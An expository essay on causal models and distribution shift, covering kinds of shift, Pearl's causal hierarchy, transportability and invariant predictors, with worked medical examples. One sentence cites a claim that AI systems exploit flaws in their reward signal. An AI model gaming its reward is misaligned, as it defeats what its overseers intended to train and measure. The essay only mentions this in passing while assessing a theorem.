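# Causal models as a route to robust learning and less dependence on priors

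## Distribution shift, priors and causal models

A causal model describes mathematically which variables in a system cause which others, not only which ones tend to occur together. Machine learning researchers are interested in such models largely because systems that learn statistical regularities from one body of data often do badly on the next, where some of those regularities no longer hold. Many researchers argue that a system that represents causes and effects would be less prone to this failure. They often add that it would depend less on its "priors", meaning, roughly, the assumptions and frequencies it absorbed in training. Assessing either claim requires some terms from statistics and from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others formalized.

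### Kinds of distribution shift

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, illustrate the failure with an invented case. A model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital that developed it but badly at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the input data differ between the two, so they try a standard statistical repair that gives more weight to the training cases most like the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different numbers at each. The right repair is to recalibrate the measurements.

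Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Each source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a year, is an environment (many papers say "domain"). Write X for the features, the inputs to a prediction, and Y for the target, the thing to predict. The joint distribution of the two factorises in two ways:

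P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y∣X) = P(Y) P(X∣Y)

P(Y∣X) is the probability of Y given X. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | A disease is commoner at one hospital but has the same symptoms |
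| Concept shift | P(Y∣X) | P(X) | A revised treatment protocol changes how similar patients fare |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(X∣Y) | P(Y) | New scanners produce different images of the same disease |

"Anti-causal" features are effects of the target, as symptoms are effects of a disease. Terminology varies across the literature. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(Y∣X), while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a change in P(X∣Y).

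Some authors also leave out the third column. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) defines each kind of shift only by what changes, so one event can belong to several kinds at once. Suppose 10% of the patients at a specialist clinic have some condition, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. A patient who tests positive then has the condition with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. At a general practice where 1% of patients have the condition, that probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The test has not changed, so this is a textbook label shift, but P(Y∣X) has also fallen from 50% to 8%.

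Anyone who knows the new rate of each outcome can easily correct for label shift by multiplying the old prediction for each outcome by P_new(Y) / P_old(Y) and rescaling so that the results add up to one. This follows from Bayes' theorem, and *Shift Happens* (2021) calls it prior probability adjustment. One must also know that the shift is label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers a causal rule of thumb, which is to assume label shift where Y causes X, as diseases cause symptoms.

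That rule already goes beyond statistics, and Butler and colleagues argue that it has to. A change in P(Y∣X) may come from a change in how the features produce the outcome, in some unobserved factor that affects both, or in which patients get into the records. These causes can look the same in the data but need different repairs. They add that in healthcare, several factors usually change together.

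### Three senses of "prior"

The 10% and the 1% in the example are priors in the first sense, that is, base rates, or how frequent an outcome or a cause is in a population. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*). A system is less dependent on priors in this sense if its predictions stay accurate when the rates change. It should not achieve this by ignoring base rates, since the correct probability after a positive result in the general practice is 8%, not 50%. We can reasonably hope that the rate forms a separate part of the system, which someone can replace without retraining the rest.

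A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities that a reasoner holds before seeing the data. The unknown can be a causal structure. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), for instance, describes networks for causal inference whose priors consist of structural causal models, which the next subsection covers. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews the influential view that people learn such priors from experience with many earlier systems, which leads them to expect certain kinds of structure in the next one. Less dependence on priors means that two reasoners who start from different distributions and see the same data end up with similar distributions. Whether they do depends partly on whether the data can distinguish the hypotheses.

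The third sense of "prior" has no standard name, so we will call it a "training association". It is a link that a model learned from its training data and applies whether or not the case at hand supports it. Abdelsamea and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector that relies on markers the scanning device leaves in the image, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. A detector independent of priors in this sense would base its output on the evidence in the scan.

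Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A detector that no longer relies on scanner markers may still have the pneumonia rate of its training hospital built into every prediction. A statistician who removes both problems by writing down a causal graph has made a strong assumption, which is a prior in the second sense.

### Structural causal models

The standard formal causal model is the structural causal model. It has background variables with a probability distribution, observed variables, and one equation, called a mechanism, for each observed variable. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background variables, which act as noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) works through a small medical example that is enough for most purposes.

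A quarter of the patients with a certain disease have a natural resistance to it, which nobody can observe. There are three equations:

- **Hypertension.** Patients with resistance develop it 95% of the time. The others never do.
- **Drug.** Physicians prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest, but depart from this rule at random in 10% of cases.
- **Survival.** With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, resistant patients survive with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3.

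A model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect but omits the numbers that describe each dependence. In this example, arrows run from resistance to hypertension, from hypertension to the drug, and from both the drug and resistance to survival. Resistance therefore affects both who gets the drug and who survives, which makes it a confounder, and a hidden one because it is unobserved.

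An intervention changes the system from outside. The simplest kind, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention. A soft intervention alters the equation for X, so that X still responds to its causes but in a new way. A new scanner or prescribing guideline is naturally modelled as a soft intervention.

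### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, which he and his co-workers call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one can learn from passive records. In the drug example, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent.

Doing concerns interventions, such as a health official ordering the drug for everyone. Only the resistant quarter would then survive, so P(survival∣do(drug)) is 0.25. If the official banned the drug, 40% would survive, so on average the drug lowers survival. It looked beneficial in the records because physicians mostly gave it to patients with hypertension, all of whom happened to be resistant. The order is also a distribution shift, and a model that had learned from the records to predict 74% survival for patients on the drug would be badly wrong after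 it.

Imagining covers counterfactual questions about what would have happened to particular cases had something been different. Komanduri and colleagues set out Pearl's recipe for answering them: infer the background variables from what actually happened, carry out the intervention in the model, and compute the result. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while only about 11% of the untreated patients who survived would still have lived if treated. So the physicians were choosing rather well whom to treat, which cannot be learned from the records or from the effect of a uniform policy.

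So far we have taken the equations as given. In practice nobody has them, and the question is how much we can learn from data alone. Pearl's example, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot work this out from its past sales figures, because customers will change their behavior in response to the new price.

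Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, there are others that imply the same answers to every question at a lower level, such as observation, but different answers to some questions at a higher level, such as intervention. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and intervention, there are no exceptions at all. However many passive observations one collects, some other model fits them perfectly but implies a different effect for some intervention.

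We can build such a rival model for the drug example. Physicians' choices ultimately depend on background variables, so we can rewrite the survival equation to refer directly to those variables instead of the drug without changing any frequency in the records. In the rival model the drug has no effect, so 44% of patients survive whether everyone takes it or no one does. Ruling out this model, even if it seems contrived, requires knowing how physicians decide, which is not recorded.

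A lack of correlation also doesn't show that a treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues also construct two models in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent, with each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome occurring a quarter of the time. In one model, half the patients recover whether or not they are treated. In the other, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

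The missing assumptions cannot always be tested statistically. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that, in general, no amount of experimental data can verify an assumption strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments, even when the time order of the variables is known. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies how much information can be missing by constructing a family of systems in which a description of fixed length answers every observational question, while the information needed to answer the interventional ones grows as the square of the system's size.

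### Identifiability and ordinary training

None of this makes causal inference hopeless. It makes it conditional on assumptions, and the term for success is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Suppose a researcher has only the records from the drug example but is willing to assume the causal graph. In that graph hypertension is the only route by which resistance affects prescribing, so it is enough to compare patients within each hypertension group and then average over the groups in proportion to their size:

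P(Y∣do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y∣x, z) P(z)

Among patients on the drug, everyone with hypertension survived, as did about 1.6% of the rest. Hypertension affects 23.75% of patients, so the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, which is 0.25. This is the correct answer, and nobody had to observe resistance or run an experiment to get it. If the rival model were true, the calculation would still give 0.25, but that answer would be wrong.

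Most machine learning makes no such assumptions. Its default is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the pool. An ERM predictor trained on the drug records with the prescription as its only feature would give the misleading 74%. With hypertension as a second feature, its predictions would stay correct even after the official's order. Yet hypertension is not a direct cause of survival in this model, because it affects survival only through the physicians' choice of drug. Once the predictor includes whether a patient took the drug, hypertension is useful only as a sign of resistance. The example therefore gives some support to both sides of the main dispute.

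Researchers take three broad positions on what this means for learning systems. The first, taken by Abdelsamea and colleagues, is to build in causal structure so that a system transfers the mechanisms that stay the same across environments and drops the correlations that do not. The second is to use every feature that helps prediction and collect more varied data. Its supporters can cite a benchmark study by Nastl and Hardt in which models given all the features beat models restricted to causal ones across 16 datasets, a result that Reddy and colleagues try to explain. The third is that designers need not build in causal structure, because any system that has become robust to enough different shifts through training will already have acquired a causal model.

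## Why causal structure should make learning robust

### Pearl's criticism of learning from data alone

The case for building causal structure into learning systems draws heavily on Pearl's criticism of machine learning. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* places almost all the learning systems of its time at the level of seeing, including both deep learning and textbook curve fitting. Researchers often object that deep learning has a different aim from curve fitting, since its practitioners try hard to avoid overfitting. Pearl replies that the aim makes no difference. If a system optimizes a property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside the data, it has the limits of the level of seeing, however sophisticated the property is.

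Applying this to robustness, he writes that we cannot expect a machine trained in one environment to do well when conditions change "unless the changes are localized and identified", and that associations are not enough to identify which mechanisms changed. His claim is only about what we can expect. A purely statistical system may still do well after a shift because the shift is small or happens not to affect the features it uses, but nobody could have known that from the training data.

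Pearl accepts that statistical prediction can be very good, and borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to show it. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals, without any theory of what was in it. The Greeks imagined the stars as holes in tubes of fire, but their habit of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth, which Pearl thinks would never have occurred to a Babylonian. This is a large concession to statistical prediction, because the Babylonian predictions remain more accurate for as long as the sky keeps moving as before.

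Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, argues that the view that all knowledge comes from data is a poor guide for research. On this view, a machine with enough data and simulated evolution would eventually arrive at causal concepts by itself. Pearl grants that human minds may have come about this way, but points out that evolution is slow and new problems often come with little data. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people had to act quickly on sparse reports from unreliable sources, and they relied on existing models of how epidemics spread and how the reports came about. He adds that only some ways of storing knowledge support answers about interventions, and that human users want answers in terms of cause and effect.

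The pandemic example calls for more reliance on prior knowledge, which is in tension with the hope that causal models reduce dependence on priors. Pearl acknowledged this in an exchange with the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, saying that even a machine searching for causal structure should be guided by what people already know about causal inference. Such structure is hard to find, and probably impossible to find without some idea of what it looks like.

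### Pearl on language models

Pearl revised part of this position because of language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still at the lowest level, where the two had placed them in their 2018 book. Pearl said they were not, and that he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information, which a program can cite without access to the underlying data. In his firing-squad puzzle, two soldiers fire on the same signal and either shot is fatal. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one soldier had held fire. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations. This prediction about a 2023 system could be tested, but no theorem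 implies it.

He was still making the same distinction in 2026. In StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, he says that more data and larger models will not remove the mathematical limits. He says language models get their information about a treatment mostly from doctors' interpretations of hospital data, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a mid-2026 interview, he explains why this is compatible with his three levels. The models answer questions about interventions because their input already contains information from that level, biased by the opinions of whoever wrote it. He says the real test would be to give a system raw patient records and some experiments to run, but no articles, and he expects today's language models to fail it.

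Pearl's argument is now about where a system's causal information came from. He no longer argues that a system trained only on passively collected data cannot answer causal questions. That source still matters for robustness. A model that gets its causal information from text may have learned that scanners differ between hospitals, but it can account for a local change that nobody has written about only if it can infer the change from the new data.

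### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

In the same interview, Pearl gives a simple example of why a causal model should cope better with such a change. An expert system diagnoses faults in cars, and a new car model comes out with the charger in a different corner of the engine. If the system stores its knowledge in the direction from causes to effects, its maintainers change only one entry. If it stores the knowledge in some other direction, the change spreads to other entries. Pearl says observations like this one persuaded him that probability alone, which he had thought sufficient, does not capture human reasoning.

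Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues made a general principle of this idea. A joint distribution factorises in many ways, and statistics by itself gives no reason to prefer one. A causal graph picks out one of them:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ∣PAᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, so each factor describes one mechanism. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The second property affects what a system can learn from unlabeled data.

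Independent mechanisms could still all change at once, which would make shifts hard to manage. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that they usually don't, and that distribution shifts come from a small number of changing factors (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022, *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*). According to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), a causal model then needs adapting only in the parts that changed, whereas a model with a non-causal factorisation needs fine-tuning as a whole.

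The hypothesis is empirical and could be false in a given case. A hospital that starts to see many more cases of a disease may buy a better test for it, so the disease rate and the measurement mechanism change together. In their healthcare framework, Butler and colleagues found that shifts normally involve several factors, which seems to count against sparsity. But whether a shift is sparse also depends on which variables are in the model, and a shift that is sparse in the full graph may not be sparse among the recorded variables. As Butler and colleagues note, if only the distribution of a hidden confounder changes, every mechanism that produces X and Y stays the same, yet P(X), P(Y) and P(Y∣X) can all change.

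Perry and colleagues point out that learning is impossible if the changes can be arbitrary, so every method has to limit them somehow, even one that drops the hypothesis.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a disease causes a symptom in 90% of the people who have it, and 20% of everyone else has the symptom for other reasons. Write π for the base rate of the disease. By Bayes' theorem,

P(disease∣symptom) = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.2(1 − π))

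With a base rate of 10%, a patient with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.33. If an outbreak raises the base rate to 50%, the probability becomes 0.82. A classifier that learned P(disease∣symptom) directly from the earlier patients will still give 0.33. A system that stores the causal factorisation, P(disease) and P(symptom∣disease), needs to re-estimate only P(disease).

It can even do this without any new diagnoses. The share of patients who have the symptom is 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), or 0.2 + 0.7π, so if a clinic finds the symptom in 55% of its patients, π is 0.5. The odds of disease before seeing the symptom have then risen from 1:9 to 1:1, so the label shift correction multiplies the old classifier's odds by nine. Its estimate of 0.33, or odds of 1:2, becomes odds of 9:2, or 0.82. A designer can therefore get the benefit from an ordinary classifier and one piece of causal knowledge,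 without building a causal model of the whole system.

But the conclusion depends on that knowledge. Suppose the base rate is still 10% and a common virus now causes the same symptom, so that 51% of people without the disease have the symptom. The clinic again finds the symptom in 55% of its patients.

| | Before | Disease becomes commoner | Virus causes the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
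| P(symptom∣disease) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(symptom∣no disease) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| P(symptom) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P(disease∣symptom) | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The correct probability has fallen to 0.16. The old classifier's 0.33 is about twice that, and the "corrected" 0.82 is about five times that, so the correction made the error much larger. This illustrates Pearl's point about identifying which mechanism changed. We cannot distinguish the outbreak from the virus using symptom counts alone. We could with a sample of confirmed diagnoses, but collecting one may be slow or expensive.

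If shifts are usually sparse, a second symptom would help distinguish the virus from the outbreak. Suppose it occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of the rest, so that 17% of patients have it at the old base rate and 45% would have it in the outbreak. If the clinic still finds it in 17%, the virus can explain the figures with only one changed mechanism. The outbreak could explain them only if the mechanism behind the second symptom had also changed, by exactly enough to cancel the rise. The data don't rule this out, but the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis gives a reason to think it unlikely.

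Some recent versions of the argument claim much more. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) blames missing causal structure for language models' made-up facts and for systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal, as well as for failures under distribution shift. His central theorem states that a predictor is safe in every environment only if it avoids all "spurious" features. However, the proof counts a feature as causal whenever its relation to the target never changes, and it assumes that the target's own mechanism never changes either. In the drug example, hypertension kept its relation to survival after the official's order without being a direct cause of survival. In the outbreak example, the target's own mechanism changed. The theorem largely restates its assumptions, which one has to check case by case.

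### When the features cause the target

The disease example is a case of anti-causal prediction. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Schölkopf and colleagues, introduced the distinction between this and causal prediction, in which the features are causes of the target. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) sets out the two cases as pairs of equations, with N for independent noise:

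- Causal: X := N_X, then Y := f(X, N_Y)
- Anti-causal: Y := N_Y, then X := f(Y, N_X)

In causal prediction, P(Y∣X) is itself a mechanism, so a change in P(X) should not affect it. Suppose that 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers in a population develop a lung disease, and that a predictor uses only smoking. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 40%, the base rate of the disease rises from 3.8% to 6.6%, but each prediction is still correct. Someone who noticed the higher base rate and applied the label shift correction would wrongly raise the smokers' risk from 15% to about 24%.

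So when the base rate rises, we should make a correction in one case but not the other. We can't tell which case we are in from a table of features and outcomes from the old population, or from the new base rate. We need to know the direction of causation. This seems to me the strongest simple argument for causal knowledge, because it requires knowing the direction of only one arrow.

The causal direction also determines what a system can learn from inputs without answers, which are usually all it has when it enters a new environment. If causes and mechanisms are independent, more examples of the causes reveal nothing about the mechanism, but examples of the effects can. Suppose causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each effect is the square of its cause. The effects then cluster near zero, with half of them below 0.25. Someone who sees only the effects, and assumes that the causes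 are spread evenly and that larger causes have larger effects, can work out from this clustering that the function is squaring. The causes alone would not reveal this, because they are spread evenly whatever the function is.

This implies that in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of examples with and without answers, the examples without answers should help in anti-causal problems but not in causal ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks agreed with this prediction, and that studies of language tasks had similar results. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) finds that extra examples of causes may even slow learning down. Causal prediction therefore needs less correction after a shift, but if the mechanism from features to target does change, the new inputs contain no sign of it.

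### Does the causal direction adapt faster?

If a causal model has fewer parts to change after a shift, it should need fewer examples to recover. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They generated data in which variable A causes variable B, and trained two models on it. One stored P(A) and P(B∣A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A∣B). Both can fit the original data equally well. The researchers then changed P(A) and continued training both models on a few examples from the new distribution.

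The model with the correct direction recovered faster, and its advantage was largest over the first few examples. This is partly because the other model may have more numbers to change. If each variable has ten possible values, the correct model has to change only the 9 free numbers in P(A), while the other may have to change all 99 of its own. The researchers then used adaptation speed as a training signal, and a system that rewarded faster recovery settled on the correct causal direction. This system learns the causal direction, which is close to the opposite of what Pearl advised in his exchange with Bengio. However, the method depends on the researchers having changed the cause.

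Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) examined that condition in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They argued that the distance the parameters have to move predicts adaptation speed better than the number of parts that change. By this measure, the model with the correct causal direction has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause. When the intervention is on the effect, the parameters of the model with the wrong direction sometimes have less far to move, so the conjecture that the causal model always adapts fastest is false.

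The disease example shows how this can happen. We store each probability p as its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a common scale for training, and measure how far each model has to move by adding up the squared changes in its three numbers. In one shift, the base rate rises from 10% to 50%. In the other, the symptom stops depending on the disease and occurs in 27% of people.

| Shift | Model from disease to symptom | Model from symptom to disease |
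|---|---|---|
| Base rate rises | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| Symptom stops depending on disease | 10.3 | 6.6 |

After the second shift, P(symptom∣disease) in the causal model has to fall from 0.9 to 0.27, a large change in log-odds. The two changes in the reversed model are more moderate. Two numbers change in each model, so counting the changes would have predicted a tie.

These results weaken the claim about speed more than the claim about modularity. The causal model still has a part that doesn't change, P(disease), which can be kept. But a learner that doesn't know which part to keep, and trains everything at once, may not benefit from using the correct causal direction.

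### What a rough graph tells a practitioner

Many practitioners could draw part of the causal graph of the system they work on, even though few know its equations. Butler and colleagues add a square node to this graph to represent the environment, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. In one of their examples, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, which often causes weight loss. If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors will catch some cancers before patients have lost much weight. The screening policy therefore gets an arrow to weight loss, which shows the designer that the link between weight loss and cancer may weaken.

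Butler and colleagues' case study of melanoma, a skin cancer, shows how a causal graph can suggest a fix. Clinicians often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, and a classifier can learn to rely on the ink. Marking habits vary between clinics, so the route from clinic to markings to image is unstable, while the route from disease to the look of the skin to image should be stable. The designer can paint the markings out of the training images, or train on several clinics and penalize features that vary with the clinic. Either fix can discard useful information, because clinicians mark moles that look suspicious and the ink therefore reflects a real, if unreliable, medical opinion. Butler and colleagues advise designers to check whether enough predictive information remains without it.

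A designer can sometimes anticipate a model's errors just by knowing that clinics have different prescribing policies. For example, a model that predicts severe dementia within two years might use prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. If the model were trained at a clinic that prescribes donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, it would learn to treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near. It would then overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs of the disease.

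Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a causal graph does not guarantee robustness, because graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. They also note that when a shift is weak, many strategies work about equally well. Some causes of failure, such as a hospital's policy targets or the professional habits of its staff, may be hard to include in a graph at all. The designer also has to specify the expected shifts in advance, mostly from expert knowledge. For example, the melanoma graph includes the markings because somebody knew that dermatologists draw on skin.

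## What causal assumptions guarantee under shift

A causal graph that marks what may change can warn a designer about fragile correlations. With strong enough assumptions, it also allows exact calculations about a new environment, or at least an upper bound on the error there. Some of these results concern the effect of an action in a new population, and others concern a predictor's error.

### Moving an experimental result to a new population

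Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when we can use an experimental result from one population to learn about another where the experiment can't be repeated. They call a causal effect transportable if the experiment and passive observations of both populations uniquely determine its value in the new population.

They express their assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with environment nodes like the one in Butler and colleagues' healthcare framework. These nodes are labelled S. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions, because drawing no arrow from an S node to a variable means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both places.

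Their main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. Let X be the treatment, Y recovery and Z age group, and let a star mark New York's probabilities. The only S node points to age. Splitting New York's recovery rate by age gives

P\*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y∣do(x), z) P\*(z∣do(x))

We can now replace both factors with things we know. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P\*(z∣do(x)) is just P\*(z). And the S node can influence recovery only through age, so among people of the same age, treatment has the same result in both cities. P\*(y∣do(x), z) is therefore equal to P(y∣do(x), z), and we get the transport formula:

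P\*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣do(x), z) P\*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's census. Suppose 20% of young people and 60% of old people recover with the treatment. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are old, the recovery rate there is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If 70% of New Yorkers are old, the rate there is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. Applying the trial's average directly to New York would underestimate the recovery rate by a third.

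Demographers have reweighted by age for over a century. The selection diagram adds a way to tell when reweighting is valid. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency affects neither treatment nor recovery, but it correlates with both because it depends on age. In Los Angeles, 80% of the old and 20% of the young are proficient, or 38% of everyone. In New York, 62% are proficient. This could be because 70% of New Yorkers are old and the link between age and language is the same as in Los Angeles. It could also be because New York has the same share of old people as Los Angeles, but 90% of its old and 50% of its young are proficient.

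If New York is older, the correct recovery rate is 0.48. If New Yorkers are just better at languages, it is 0.32, and the researchers should ignore the difference between the cities. Reweighting by language proficiency gives 0.37, which is wrong in either case. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the researchers cannot tell from the distribution of the recorded variables which explanation is correct, because nobody recorded age.

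The formula also changes if the treatment affects Z. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol, and people in the new population respond to it with a different change in cholesterol. The weights must then be the cholesterol levels of people in that population who take the drug:

P\*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣do(x), z) P\*(z∣x)

This is correct only if no hidden factor influences both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol. If the populations differ only in who chooses treatment, the trial's result applies unchanged, because random assignment removed the effect of that choice. But if an S node points directly to recovery, the trial may not help, and the researchers would have to work out the effect from the new population's own records.

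For more complicated diagrams, researchers can test transportability mechanically with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a causal effect is transportable exactly when these rules can turn it into an expression in which S never appears in the same term as a "do". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever one exists. So if the procedure fails, a larger trial will not help, and the researchers need a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

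The data can also come from several sources. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which one source has only observational data and another has experiments on two variables, one of which cannot be manipulated in the target population. The formula takes one factor from each source, and neither source has to resemble the target population as a whole.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because the researcher has to know where the two populations do not differ. A very cautious researcher could put an S node on every variable, but then no result would transfer from one population to the other.

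### The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors

The designer of a predictor often has no data from the environments where people will use it. The standard guarantee therefore concerns the worst case, meaning the environment with the highest error among those the assumptions allow. A minimax predictor makes this worst-case error as small as possible.

Suppose that the features include all the direct causes of the target, that the target's mechanism never changes, and that the other mechanisms may change in any way. Then the best predictor based only on the direct causes is minimax:

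f_causal ∈ argmin_f sup_P E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

Here P ranges over every allowed environment, and the expectation is the average squared error. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Haavelmo with first formalizing the underlying idea that a prediction from direct causes stays valid under interventions on other variables.

The proof compares the causal predictor with an arbitrary rival. For any environment, we can construct a second one in which the direct causes and the target behave exactly as before, but all the other features are random noise. The assumptions allow this because the mechanisms of those features may change in any way. The causal predictor has the same error in both environments, and no rival can beat it in the second, because the other features contain no information about the target there. So whatever error the causal predictor has in one environment,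 the rival has at least as much in another.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a more general version. They call a set of features invariant if the distribution of the target given those features is the same in every environment. They show that the best predictor from an invariant set minimizes worst-case error when everything else may change. The target's direct causes form such a set as long as nobody intervenes on the target. A researcher can test whether a set was invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will be invariant in a new one.

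### When does the causal predictor win?

A simple example shows how much this guarantee costs. Let

- Y = X₁ + U
- X₂ = aY + V

where X₁, U and V are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Y might be the severity of a disease, X₁ an exposure that causes it, and X₂ a laboratory reading whose sensitivity a depends on the laboratory. The training data come from a laboratory with a = 1.

The causal predictor is X₁. Its error is the variance of U, which is 1 for every a. Ordinary least squares with both features gives the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a laboratory with sensitivity a, its average squared error is

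(a² − 3a + 3)/2

| a | Causal predictor, X₁ | Full predictor, (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Best predictor for that a |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The full predictor has a larger error than the causal one only if a is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62, so it remains the better choice even if the new laboratory's readings are half or twice as sensitive as the old one's. But its error grows roughly as the square of a, without limit. The causal predictor gives up some accuracy, as the last column shows. At a = −1 the reading is just as informative as it was in training, and a designer who knew that its sign had flipped could get the error back down to 0.5.

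In this example, the case for ignoring an effect of the target depends on whether its relation to the target might vanish or reverse, as well as on the strength of the shift. At a = 0 the reading is pure noise, so no predictor can have an error below 1. If a designer thinks a = 0 is possible, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one that uses X₁ alone. But if the designer is sure that a lies between 0.5 and 2, the full predictor's worst error is 0.875, so the causal predictor is not minimax. For any bounded range of positive values, giving some weight to X₂ lowers the worst error.

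Designers may also care more about the average case than the worst case. If a varies between laboratories with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the full predictor's average error is (1 + s²)/2, so the causal predictor does better on average only if s is above 1. If a is normally distributed with s = 1, it is negative in about 16% of laboratories, and their readings move in the wrong direction.

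Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for models of this form, in which an effect of the target has a different coefficient in each environment. If the coefficients are zero on average, a predictor trained on pooled data from several environments never beats the causal one on average, because any link it learns between the effect and the target arose by chance in those environments. If their average isn't zero, the causal predictor does better once the coefficients vary enough. This advantage depends on having a limited number of training environments. With unlimited environments drawn from the same population as the new ones, pooling would minimise the average error directly, and it could not do worse than the causal predictor, which is one of the candidates. More varied training data can therefore remove the advantage, if the data vary in the same way as the new environments.

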